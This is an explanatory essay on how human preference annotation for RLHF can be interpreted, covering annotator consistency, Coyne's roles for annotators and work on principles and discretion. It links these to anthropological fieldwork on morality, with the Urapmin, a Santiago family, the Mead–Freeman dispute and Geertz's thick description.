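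This comparison uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of prompts that the same person had rated. A low ratio means that someone rates the prompts within a theme similarly. But a theme can include both mild and serious requests, so an annotator who reacted only to the topic could score as more consistent than one who judged each request on its details.

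The paper's most striking result uses the same measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Their detailed results list 17 reversals when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they drew only from the other half. The verdict evidently depends on which five people are drawn. The reversals don't show that the filtered verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

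They advise showing annotators some items twice. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost about $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which would expose someone who scores greetings at random but would be less informative about choices between two answers. An annotator who picks A three times out of four will make the same choice twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, while one who picks at random will do so 50% of the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, the first would average 12.5 matches and the second 10, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Repeats are therefore better for describing a whole dataset than for distinguishing annotators with weak preferences from those with none.

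### Consistent annotators who mean different things

Someone can also pass every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Suppose three annotators are choosing the more helpful reply to the daughter. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and the third wants a reply the daughter can act on today. Each applies her own reading every time, so each looks reliable. They might well agree if they discussed what the word meant, but without that discussion their disagreement looks like a conflict of values.

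Annotators may give different ratings because they hold different values or because they read the instructions differently. Psychologists who design tests call the second problem measurement non-invariance. If the annotators' values differ, a company might reasonably give different users different answers, but if they only read the instructions differently, it should rewrite the instructions.

Statistics can help find such cases. In an analysis of differential item functioning, researchers match people from different groups whose overall ratings are similar, then look for items on which the groups still differ. This can show that a word works differently for two groups, but not what either group takes it to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer asks people how they understood a question and how they reached their answer.

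The two explanations can be hard to separate even in an interview, because a disagreement about a word may come from people's values. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, give the example of a statement that blames immigrants for all of a country's problems. Some people would call it hate speech and others a political opinion, though they may all oppose hate speech. More careful instructions would settle which label to use but not who was right.

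### Whose judgement an annotator gives

Annotators also learn what their employer wants. In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that InstructGPT's developers were open about their annotators' role and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The developers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants by comparing the applicants' judgements with their own, using 75% agreement as a rough cut-off.

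Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its early work on RLHF. It let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. It banned a few for very poor work, and it too had a chat channel for hard cases.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that an annotator can play. Under extension, she applies the developers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. Under evidence, she helps them find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, she belongs to a representative group with the standing to decide how the system should behave, a sort of "mini-legislature". Each role calls for a different question about the two replies to the daughter:

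| Role | Question | Suitable annotators | Disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply best fits company policy? | People who judge as the developers would | Someone has misread the policy |
| Evidence about facts | Which reply is likelier to leave the father well informed? | People who know about such conversations | Someone is probably mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | Which reply would families like this one find acceptable? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
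| Authority | Which reply should the assistant give? | A random, representative sample of the public | The group needs a fair way to settle it |

Annotators for InstructGPT had instructions to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne thinks these instructions left them unsure whose idea of harmlessness to apply. Some may follow what they take to be company policy, some their own conscience, and some their guess at what the public would say. The dataset would then mix answers to several questions, which Coyne suspects partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

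Developers who want to know what a community thinks can also undermine that purpose by dismissing annotators who disagree with them. A company that selects annotators for agreeing with its staff, but presents them as representatives of the public, appears to share responsibility for the results while keeping nearly all the control. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers have called "agency laundering".

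These roles make the repeat tests harder to interpret, because an annotator who has learned a company's guidelines thoroughly may give the same answer every time. Her answers would then be evidence about the guidelines, not about her own values, as with the standard of helpfulness that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss.

Coyne advises dividing annotation into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about facts, while judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about a community. He thinks extension or authority can be appropriate when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter. The father's diagnosis seems to be such a case. His scheme does not determine how much each quality should count when they conflict, and he acknowledges that someone would have to choose a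 role for that decision too.

### How much room the principles leave

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much freedom annotators would still have when following written principles. They borrow the idea of discretion from law, where judges must decide cases that the rules do not settle. An annotator has discretion when the principles conflict, or when none of them favours either answer.

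Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, to the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and to a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For every pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. For instance, a principle of respecting non-Western views might favour one answer while a principle of being helpful might favour the other. In the remaining pairs, either no principle favoured an answer or the principles were in "consensus", which the researchers define as at least one principle favouring an answer and none favouring the other.

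When there was a consensus, the annotators chose against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare current alignment practice to a kangaroo court.

That seems too harsh on the annotators. Nobody had given them these 21 principles, and Anthropic had told its annotators to use their own understanding of harm. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, so an annotator who contradicted it may have cared about something that was not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. As an annotator, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus consisted of its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted it in 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF.

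Cases where principles conflict are more informative because they show which ones annotators tended to favor. In HH-RLHF, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one might expect in comparisons about harm. They didn't favor any principle every time. A large set of forced choices can show how a group tends to rank its principles if someone first supplies a suitable list of them.

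Buyl and colleagues then checked whether training preserved this ranking. The reward models they trained on the human choices put between 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators. The language models they trained with those reward models reversed between 44% and 71% of the pairs. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half. They tested the language models by asking each one which of two answers was better, so the results may not describe how the models write. The results do suggest that when a reward model has taken on its annotators' priorities, developers can't assume that the language model trained with it has too.

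### Asking annotators to explain their ratings

If a rating depends on how the annotator read the text and on her background, developers could ask her about both. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Label from Somewhere* with 30 workers on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They call the method reflexive annotating, from "reflexivity", the social science term for examining how one's own position affects what one sees. Researchers usually apply it to themselves.

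The workers first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and disability status, and how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Afterwards they reread each advertisement, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more aspects of their identity, and briefly explained the link. Five later gave one-hour interviews about the task.

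Their notes show that people can interpret the same words very differently. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that this made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman took it to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. Another Black woman objected that the advertisement treated darker skin as inferior. When she rated the job advertisement, she wrote about gender instead, so recording her ethnicity would not have shown which part of her background mattered to each rating.

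Writing also led some workers to reconsider. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and might exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. Others described the limits of their knowledge, such as difficulty relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

Some notes were hard to interpret without an interview. One worker highlighted a passage about women's input without saying whether she approved of it. She told the interviewer she had thought her approval was obvious. Another criticised the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but labelled the comment "gender", perhaps because that category was more familiar.

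The task may have created some of the reasons it recorded. Arzberger and colleagues asked workers how their social identity had shaped their perception, after two exercises about identity, so a worker whose identity had played no part would still have felt some pressure to say it had. This is the problem of constructed preferences again, but with explanations instead of ratings. Every worker did the exercises, so the study can't show how people would have rated the texts without them. The researchers recognise that some of the engagement was performative. They also chose texts for their many cues about fairness, and a typical pair of chatbot answers would probably prompt less reflection.

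Some of the workers found taking part uncomfortable. One man found it emotional to remember trying to fit in as a child. A white woman said thinking about her advantages made her feel guilty, and another worried about who would see her personal information until she learned that Prolific would not share it. Some wrote almost nothing, including a man whose whole comment was "Women". The researchers interpret such answers as a decision to hold back, but workers who were rushing could have written the same thing.

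The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 for each text. That is within the range Lambert gives for a single ordinary comparison. Reading the responses costs more. Two researchers coded each one separately and then met to discuss their interpretations, which a company with hundreds of thousands of comparisons could not do for all of them. Arzberger and colleagues suggest keeping the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

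### Annotators at work

The workers in that study knew that researchers were interested in their thoughts. Much less is public about what annotators do on an ordinary day, such as whether they read both answers to the end, what they ask in the chat room, or how they decide when the guidelines don't fit.

There is more research on related jobs. Books such as Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019), which Arzberger and colleagues cite, cover online piecework in general. Reports on content moderation and safety labelling describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily quotas, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review this evidence and warn that little of it comes directly from preference ranking. Many annotators work for outside contractors, and public sources seldom show whether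 the same people do both safety labelling and ranking.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and put off practical advice. The stress could come from safety labelling they also do, or from ranking answers to prompts about abuse, violence or suicide.

They use a simple model to explain why a large workforce might not average out the effect. Suppose that annotators would normally split evenly between two answers, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting one. If a fifth of the choices come from annotators under strain, the more comforting answer is chosen 53% of the time instead of 50%, however many annotators the company hires. Training can then magnify this difference, as it can any consistent difference in scores.

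Shared conditions also reduce the amount of information in a dataset. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group are even slightly correlated (at 0.1), their answers contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the correlation for RLHF annotators.

If the hypothesis is right, an annotator's preference for comforting answers should grow with the amount of distressing material she has seen, mainly for prompts about distress. To test this, a researcher would need to know who made each choice, when, and what that person had read beforehand. Public datasets sometimes include times and annotator IDs but rarely record what each annotator had read, so a direct test depends on companies' own files. Even those files would not show how annotators understood the work, so Coyne recommends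 interviews about the experience of annotating.

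## Participant observation and the anthropology of morality

A company that wanted to know what annotators do on an ordinary day could send someone to sit with them for a year. Anthropologists have worked this way for a century. Bronisław Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, did much to make it the standard method. He pitched his tent in the village because he thought a researcher who stayed with other Europeans and called villagers in for questioning would learn the villagers' rules without seeing how they lived with those rules.

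### From arrival to interpretation

To begin, a fieldworker may need a permit from the state and approval from an ethics board, but the most important permission comes from the people she wants to live with, and usually one or two of them vouch for her. Her choice of sponsor affects what she hears. Patients may tell a different story to a researcher who arrives with the head of the clinic than to one who arrives with a patient's cousin. She also needs a role that people understand, such as lodger or volunteer, because few people can relax around someone who only watches.

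The ethnographer then learns the language, which can take much of the first year. Moral words rarely have exact equivalents. Robbins (2007), in *Between Reproduction and Freedom*, describes the Urapmin, a group of about 390 people in Papua New Guinea, whose word *fitom* means something like shame. *Fitom* covers many kinds of social discomfort, and the Urapmin generally count it as a sin because they often associate it with anger. An English speaker who connects shame with modesty might expect them to approve of it.

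An ethnographer who joins in the weeding or the cooking makes mistakes, and people correct her. Their corrections reveal rules that nobody had thought to mention.

Most fieldworkers take notes every day, jotting down words and phrases as things happen and writing a full account the same evening, before they forget. They record who was present and, where possible, people's exact words, and they keep their own guesses separate. For example, they would record that an uncle left before the meal separately from their guess that he was offended, so that they or a sceptical colleague could interpret his leaving differently a year later.

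A quarrel or a marriage negotiation may run through dozens of field-note entries over several months. The researcher can then compare what people said at the start, what they did when keeping to it meant giving something up, and how they explained it afterwards. She checks her interpretations against each new case and pays most attention to the cases that don't fit. After church one day, Robbins followed a long discussion among the Urapmin about young women who were too ashamed to preach. They began to distinguish good shame, which someone feels when caught doing wrong, from bad shame, which stops people doing what they should. Robbins kept his general account, in which the Urapmin regard shame as a sin, but noted that they had not settled the matter themselves.

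A longer stay gives a researcher more chances to see infrequent events. Suppose the family of the father with cancer argues openly about his treatment once every two months. A researcher who visits for one day has less than a 2% chance of being there for an argument, while one who lives nearby for a year will almost certainly see one and probably several.

Ethnographers who stay in a community also learn rules that few survey designers would think to ask about. Among the Urapmin, for example, it is a moral failure to take a gift from the floor instead of from the giver's hand. On a questionnaire, people can also describe themselves as they would like to be, but that image is harder to keep up in front of an ethnographer for a year.

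### Where anthropologists look for ethics

A fieldworker has to decide which of her notes concern values. For most of the twentieth century, many anthropologists followed the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that morality consists of the rules that bind a society together. A proper description of a society would therefore include its morality. In a 2002 article that Didier Fassin calls a landmark, James Laidlaw objected that on this view "the moral means everything and nothing".

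Laidlaw (2017), in *Ethics / morality*, explains that Durkheim's account treats freedom only as how willingly people do what society requires of them anyway, which leaves little to say about someone who doubts the rules or wants to live by a higher standard than the neighbours do. Laidlaw draws on the later work of Michel Foucault, who thought that people can step back from their own conduct, examine it and work to change themselves. A fieldworker who accepts this will record the rules and also ask what sort of person someone is trying to become, and through what exercises.

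According to his University of Cambridge profile, Laidlaw came to this view through his work on Jainism. He had studied the Jains of Jaipur, in India. Many of them are merchants, and they revere ascetics committed to complete non-violence. Lay Jains can't run a business by the ascetics' standards, but they use rituals to live by some of those standards. A list of what Jain society requires would not show how much of the ascetic life a particular merchant had taken on, or why.

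Robbins finds Laidlaw's argument cogent but worries that talk of freedom could turn Western common sense into a universal theory. Laidlaw replies that Westerners disagree fiercely about freedom and have no common sense view of it, and that anthropologists who avoid the word will fail to notice ideas of freedom elsewhere. The reply is fair, though Rasmus Dyring still finds anthropologists' use of the term ambiguous. A fieldworker needs to know whether "freedom" covers any conscious choice or only one that a person could defend.

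Jarrett Zigon, who has studied moral life in Russia, distinguished morality from ethics differently in his 2007 article *Moral Breakdown and the Ethical Demand*. He argued that people are moral mostly out of habit. They enter what he calls ethics when something goes wrong and they have to work out consciously what to do, with the aim of returning to unreflective habit. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who gave the example of a carpenter who hardly notices his hammer until it breaks. A fieldworker who follows Zigon looks for occasions when habit fails and people have to think about how to act.

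Lambek, Das and colleagues (2015), in *Four Lectures on Ethics*, refuse to treat ethics as a separate part of life. Michael Lambek describes the ethical as a quality of action, better expressed by an adverb than a noun. It might appear in someone's tone of voice or in how they keep a commitment. Veena Das gives the example of a parent who promises a child an ice cream after work, puts it off until the next day, then puts it off again. Without anyone needing to use a word like "good", the child is learning what a promise is, how far to trust this parent's word and how much she herself matters.

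Das thinks anthropologists pay too much attention to breakdowns and dilemmas and too little to what happens in between. One of her examples comes from Sylvain Perdigon's fieldwork in the Palestinian refugee camps of Tyre, in Lebanon. Perdigon had documented how families struggled to get by, yet people denied that their lives as a whole were poor. When he asked one woman how she had learned as a child what poverty meant, she remembered her mother and brothers politely refusing gifts of meat, money and clothes at Ramadan while barely hiding their feelings. But they could accept second-hand clothes from her brother's best friend, who was close enough to the family to sleep at their house. Another friend used to put a coin behind her ear and pretend it was calling to her. She would search her family's faces for a sign of whether she could take it, and find none.

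A questionnaire on poverty would have recorded only the denial. Observation alone did not reveal these memories either, since they came out only in response to a question, but Perdigon had learned from his time in the camps that there was something to explain.

Laidlaw reports two objections to this approach, which anthropologists call ordinary ethics. The first is that if all action has an ethical side, the ethical may again become indistinguishable from the social, as it was for Durkheim. The second is that supporters may assume ordinary ethics contains only things they approve of. Das partly anticipates the second objection. She warns that everyday acts can turn into violence, and she discusses a man near Manchester who wore a balaclava to local pubs on Sundays and called it his religion. He did this because a politician had felt obliged to apologise for remarks about women who cover their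 faces. But Das presents this as an example of the temptation to escape the everyday, so critics could reply that she still counts kindness as ordinary ethics and hostility as a departure from it.

Robbins tries to show when Durkheim is right about morality and when Laidlaw is. Where a culture has settled which of its values comes first, people follow routine and take moral comfort in it. Where values conflict, people become aware that they are choosing and start to worry about morality. Zigon also connects conscious ethics with disruption, but Robbins thinks the disruption can last. Lay Jains, for example, live with a permanent conflict between the values of the merchant and those of the ascetic.

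Robbins takes his idea of a value from the anthropologist Louis Dumont, who held that values rank the other elements of a culture. A researcher infers the ranking from how life is organised, by observing which elements give way to others. Western parents, for example, try to treat their children equally, but equality of outcome gives way when it conflicts with the market. Economists similarly infer preferences from choices, but Robbins looks at how institutions fit together and doesn't assume that the ranking is complete.

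A fieldworker staying with the father's family might underline different passages in her notes depending on whom she had been reading:

| Anthropologist | What to look for | A passage she might underline |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw | Efforts to become a certain kind of person | The daughter says she is trying to stop telling her parents comfortable lies |
| Zigon | The moment when habit fails | The father asks outright what is wrong with him |
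| Lambek and colleagues | Small acts and ways of speaking | An aunt changes the subject and warms up his soup |
| Robbins | Values that compete over the same act | The daughter calls silence loving when she is with her relatives and dishonest when she is at work |

### The Urapmin between two moralities

The Urapmin, who live by gardening and hunting, came under colonial rule only in the late 1940s, and no Western missionary ever worked among them directly. A Christian revival spread through the highlands in the late 1970s, and within about a year the whole Urapmin community had converted to a charismatic form of Christianity, in which believers receive gifts of the Holy Spirit. When Robbins began his fieldwork in early 1991, everyone he became close to was struggling to live as a good Christian.

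They had a pressing reason, since they believed that Jesus might return at any moment and judge them for all time. Leaders often lectured the village on good behaviour as people were waking up. At church, at least three times a week, pastors preached on the New Testament's lists of virtues and vices, and sitting quietly through the service was itself a moral achievement. People confessed their sins in detail to a pastor or deacon and then took part in a *Spirit disko*, a violent dance in which the Holy Spirit fought to throw the sins out of their bodies, until they collapsed on the church floor. The relief did not last, because anger and strong desire were also sins, and someone might covet a neighbour's crops just walking to the garden.

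Robbins attributes this anxiety to the conflict between two moralities. In the older one, an act is good if it creates or maintains relationships, so sharing food is good and eating alone is bad. People need to be lawful, which means honouring the ties they already have, but they also need some wilfulness, because somebody has to push others into starting a garden or a village together. The Urapmin admired people who balanced lawfulness and wilfulness.

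Even then, people faced a difficulty that Robbins calls the paradox of lawfulness. In such a small community, giving a gift to a sister means not giving it to an in-law, and hunting with a father-in-law means leaving out a brother, so even the most dutiful act can make somebody angry or envious. People could tolerate this under the older standard because they ultimately judged each other by the number and quality of their relationships.

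By the Christian standard, God judges each person individually. Anger is a sin in whoever feels it, and wilfulness is a sin because it so often leads to anger, even when it creates relationships. The safest course is to withdraw, and many Urapmin stayed out of marriage negotiations and the founding of villages as much as they could. By the older standard, however, someone who withdraws is selfish and close to being a "rubbish" person, one without relationships.

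The Urapmin did not want to give up their new Christian morality, but they could not give up the older one. The Christianity they had adopted offered few models for organising a society, a job that in the West falls largely to the market and the state. The Urapmin had hardly any cash economy and their government was far away, so they still depended on relatives and neighbours to garden and hunt with.

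If a survey team had asked the Urapmin in 1991 whether it is better to keep a peaceful heart or to build ties with others, most might well have chosen the peaceful heart, because Christianity dominated public life. The team would then have concluded that the Urapmin ranked Christian values first, and missed that the same people still saw those who withdrew from others as selfish. An even split would have looked like indifference or two opposed camps, but Robbins's account suggests that most people held both values strongly. Respondents would also have had to choose between the two as if they were separate acts, when a single gift to a sister can honour one tie, slight another and put the giver's soul at risk.

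A survey would also have had trouble with translation. Christianity Today's *Conviction of Sin, Hope for Redemption* (2006), a review of Robbins's book on the Urapmin, notes that "sin" seemed to fit easily into their category of taboo, meaning things that cannot be done. But Robbins argues that Christian moral ideas changed subtly as the Urapmin adopted them, so researchers who used the local word for sin in a survey could have misread the answers.

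A simpler explanation of the Urapmin's anxiety is that strict Protestants worry about sin everywhere. Robbins replies that many people of similar faith worry about some parts of life, such as sex, while following routine in others, such as work. A reviewer of his article pointed out that a society can be full of moralising speeches without its members thinking hard about morality. Robbins answers that private conversations closely matched the public ones, which only someone with access to both could know. But he writes in the article that "many" people withdrew from social life without saying whether that means 60 or 200, which a short survey could have established.

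### A grandmother in Santiago

The Urapmin talked about morality all the time, which made Robbins's task easier. Clara Han's *Precariousness and Everyday Life* (2014) describes a family that expressed an important value mostly through routine. Han began fieldwork in 2012 in a poor neighbourhood of Santiago, Chile, that police had occupied for years. A woman she calls Martita had lost her youngest son, Camilo, in a police raid about a month before his first child was due. Every night Martita kissed her fingers, touched them to his portrait and wished him good night. His picture also hung in the bedroom of the child's mother, and relatives and friends carried it on key chains.

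One winter evening the baby, Vivi, who could not yet talk, kept pointing at Han and then at the photograph of her father. Martita told Han to lift her up to her papá. Vivi went quiet and leaned her head against his arm in the picture, and her great-grandmother said softly that he was calling her. In the car later, Martita said this calling made her anxious, because she wanted her son to rest and feared he was still on the earth. When Han returned in August 2014, Vivi was nearly three and could explain that her father was in heaven, and that he wasn't sad, because he was there with her uncle, whom the police had also killed.

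In the scenes Han describes, nobody said that a dead man should go on being a father to his daughter, but the family acted on that belief with pictures and goodnights. The belief sometimes conflicted with Martita's wish that he should be at peace. If a questionnaire had asked Martita how important family was to her, she would presumably have chosen the highest number, as might most of her neighbours. Her answer would not have shown the belief, the wish, or how the family had learned to live with both.

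The evidence has weaknesses. Han took part in the scene herself by lifting the child, and her account of what it meant is partly interpretation. Because of the police surveillance, she also uses pseudonyms and composite characters to protect people, so a reader can't be sure that everything she writes about Martita happened to one woman.

### Samoa and Tepoztlán

Readers usually have to trust a fieldworker's account because nobody else was there. On a few occasions a second anthropologist has studied much the same people and disagreed.

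Margaret Mead went to American Samoa in 1925, aged 23, and stayed about nine months. She lodged with an American naval family and studied 68 girls and young women in three villages on the island of Ta'ū. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she reported that they grew up with much less turmoil than American teenagers, and that casual affairs before marriage were common. Derek Freeman, who had begun fieldwork in Western Samoa in 1940, attacked the book in 1983, five years after Mead's death. He described a strict, competitive society that prized virginity and had a good deal of violence. He later argued that Mead had fallen for a hoax, after one of her Samoan companions, by then an old woman, recalled that she and a friend had joked to Mead about spending their nights with boys.

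The hoax is doubtful. Martin Orans went through Mead's field notes for *Not Even Wrong* (1996) and concluded that she had not been fooled, and Paul Shankman later found that Freeman had used the interviews with the old woman selectively. But Orans also thought many of Mead's general claims were too vague for any evidence to refute. Her own tables show that roughly half of the girls past puberty had no sexual experience with men, which would be hard to guess from her main chapters.

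Mead and Freeman worked on different islands, years apart, and knew different people. Mead was a young woman who talked mostly to girls, while Freeman held a chiefly title and sat with the chiefs. Part of their dispute may come from the difference between values and conduct, because a community can honour virginity, especially in the daughters of high-ranking families, while many of its young people have affairs. If so, Freeman had better evidence of what Samoan elders thought was right, and Mead had better evidence of what some girls did. Lambek calls the anthropology of ethics a conversation rather than a science that tests hypotheses. That may be the right approach to how people understand their lives, but finding out how common the affairs were requires counting them.

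Robert Redfield worked in Tepoztlán, a Mexican village south of the capital, in 1926 and 1927 and described a fairly harmonious community with a shared way of life. Oscar Lewis arrived in 1943 with a team of assistants and found poverty, envy, distrust and quarrels over land. Lewis did not think that changes in the village over those sixteen years explained most of the difference between the two accounts, and he blamed Redfield's theory of folk societies for much of it.

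Redfield replied in *The Little Community* (1955) that he and Lewis had each been guided by a hidden question. His own was what these people enjoy, and Lewis's was what they suffer from. His reply implies that two experienced researchers could spend months in the same village and come away with nearly opposite accounts of its values, depending on what they were inclined to notice. The wording of a survey can also bias its results, but readers can examine the wording and object to it. Readers of Redfield's first book couldn't do this with the question that had guided him.

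### Answers to the critics

Since the 1980s, anthropologists have increasingly described their own part in what they report, a practice they call reflexivity. Han does this when she tells us who lifted the child. If Mead had written more about where she slept and whom she could not talk to, readers could have judged her claims better from the start. But a fieldworker can report only the influences she has noticed. Readers still depend on her description of herself, and they can't tell from it how different the results would have been with a different fieldworker.

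Revisits by other researchers can check an ethnographer's account. Annette Weiner went to the Trobriand Islands in the 1970s and found that women there exchanged large quantities of banana-leaf bundles and skirts after a death, which gave them a public importance that Malinowski had largely overlooked. She probably could not have shown this from his notes alone. But when a revisit contradicts the original, it is often hard to say why. The sociologist Michael Burawoy has pointed out that two accounts may differ because the researchers had different relations with the people or different theories, or because the place itself had changed. Anyone revisiting the Urapmin now would face this difficulty, since they can no longer be observed as they were in 1991.

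A team can compare observations made at the same time. Men and women on the team may hear different things, and members can challenge each other's interpretations before publication. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Sudden Shock of Care*, an interview given during a pandemic, Aidan Seale-Feldman calls the idea that ethnography is an individual practice limiting and exclusionary, and recommends collaborative work. But Lewis had a team in Tepoztlán, and critics could still say that it shared his interest in suffering. In the 1950s, John and Beatrice Whiting gave six teams a common field guide for studying how children grow up in six societies. This made the results easier to compare, but the more a guide fixes in advance, the more fieldwork resembles a survey and the less likely researchers are to find something like the gift on the floor.

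Small samples remain a problem for all of these studies. If one family in ten handles illness in some unusual way, a researcher who knows five families well has a 59% chance of meeting none of the unusual ones. With 20 families the chance is still 12%. Ethnographers often reply that they want to understand how a way of life works, and that one well-chosen case can show that something is possible. That is reasonable as long as they don't generalize from a few families to what "the Samoans believe".

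Such phrases also raise the question of who has the right to speak for a people. Many Samoans resented Mead's portrayal of them as promiscuous, and some resented Freeman's portrayal of them as violent, but for decades outsiders did most of the arguing. Some anthropologists now ask the people they describe to correct their drafts or write with them. This catches mistakes and gives people some control over what others read about them, but someone still has to choose whom to ask. Samoan chiefs would probably have corrected Mead's draft differently from the girls she talked to.

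## Thick description and the meaning of acts

A fieldworker can record exactly when an uncle left a family meal and still not know whether he was offended. To tell, she has to know what leaving early means in that family. Gilbert Ryle wrote about a general form of this problem in the 1960s, and Clifford Geertz built a theory of ethnography on his answer.

### Twitches and winks

Ryle imagined several boys who each quickly close their right eyelids. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retells the example:

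- One boy has a twitch and means nothing by it.
- Another winks at a friend as a secret signal.
- A third parodies the wink, to amuse his friends by showing how clumsy it was.
- Before trying this in public, the parodist may rehearse at home in front of a mirror.

The thin description, that a boy rapidly contracted his right eyelids, is true of the twitch, the wink, the parody and the rehearsal. A thick description would tell them apart and suggest what each boy cares about. The twitch expresses no value. The wink suggests loyalty to a friend, and perhaps some pleasure in leaving others out. The parodist prizes a good joke above the winker's feelings, and the boy rehearsing at the mirror wants to be good at parody. Geertz adds that the original winker may have been faking, to make onlookers believe in a conspiracy that did not exist. In that case, the parodist has misunderstood what he is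 mocking.

Ryle thought that a boy who winks performs a single act when he moves his eyelid to mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes his example of a statesman who ends a war by writing his surname on a peace treaty. A better camera would not reveal the meaning of a wink, because there is no extra event to record. An observer needs to know what the boy intended and what a wink conventionally means among his friends.

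Freeman (2014) cites the literary scholar Stephen Greenblatt, who points out that thickness belongs to the description, not to the act, and that a very detailed description can still be thin. For example, a company could log every movement of an annotator's mouse and learn nothing about why she chose Reply B.

### A sheep raid in Morocco

Geertz's own example is a story an informant told him in Morocco in 1968 about events in the central highlands in 1912. The French had just arrived and had banned the *mezrag*, a pact under which traders worked with the backing of a tribal sheikh, but people kept using it. One night, robbers from a tribe rebelling against the French broke into the house of a Jewish trader called Cohen, killed two visiting traders and took Cohen's goods.

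Under the old rules, Cohen could claim *'ar*, damages of four or five times the value of the goods. A French captain said he could not officially allow this, but Cohen could go at his own risk. Cohen set out with his sheikh and a small armed party, and they seized a flock of sheep from the robbers' tribe. The tribe rode out ready to fight, saw who had taken the flock, and decided to talk. They settled on 500 sheep, which Cohen picked out one by one. When he came back past the fort, the French did not believe his story. They accused him of spying for the rebels, put him in prison and kept the sheep.

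A thin description would say that armed men drove off a flock and that one of them later returned with 500 animals. Geertz distinguishes the meanings that the events had for the people involved:

| Party | What they took themselves to be doing | Value this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Collecting what the trade pact entitled him to | Justice |
| The sheikh | Backing his trader's claim against another tribe | Honour |
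| The robbers' tribe | Paying for what its members had done | Responsibility, and avoiding a feud |
| The French | Showing who was now in charge | Obedience to the state |

Somebody had earlier stolen a single, nearly worthless sheepskin from Cohen, and the sheikh had executed seven of his own kinsmen for it. The executions make more sense as a defence of the sheikh's word to a trader, but an economist who inferred his values from that exchange might conclude that he cared more about sheepskins than about his relatives.

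Knowing these meanings would not have allowed anyone to predict the outcome. As Geertz points out, the sheikh could have refused to help, the other tribe could have fought, and the French could have let Cohen keep the sheep.

The evidence is also limited, since Geertz quotes one person's account, given 56 years after the events, and no testimony from the captain or the robbers. He acknowledges the general difficulty, writing that anthropologists' data are their own constructions of other people's constructions of what is going on. Only members of a culture can give a first-hand interpretation of it, and anthropologists interpret those interpretations.

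### Four reasons for one click

At least four thick descriptions might fit an annotator's choice of Reply B, which asks who in the family should decide whether to tell the father. The annotator may be deferring to the family's elders. She may want to protect the father from fear, and expect a family discussion to delay the news. She may distrust doctors and want his relatives to question the diagnosis before anyone repeats it to him. Or she may have no view about disclosure and find Reply A bossy.

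Each reason implies something different about what she would want in another case. A developer could therefore test them by changing one detail of the scene and asking her to choose again:

| Reason for choosing B | Changed detail that should move her to A | Evidence from outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to elders | The eldest uncle has already said that the father should be told | Whom she consults before big decisions in her own family |
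| Protection from fear | The father says that not knowing frightens him more | Whether she softens bad news when no elder is involved |
| Distrust of doctors | A relative who is a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis | Whether she usually seeks second opinions |
| Dislike of A's tone | A gives the same advice more gently | Which words in A she underlines when asked what bothered her |

The answers in the middle column would all be forced choices, so pairwise comparisons can be a good way to test a thick description once someone has thought of it. The tests are harder to interpret if an annotator has more than one reason for her choice. Suppose she defers to elders and also dislikes A's tone, and either reason is enough to make her choose B. She would still choose B if only one detail changed, so a researcher who tried each change separately might wrongly rule out both reasons. To cover every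 combination of four details, he would need 2⁴ = 16 comparisons per annotator. He would still miss any reason he hadn't listed, such as a guess about which reply the company wanted.

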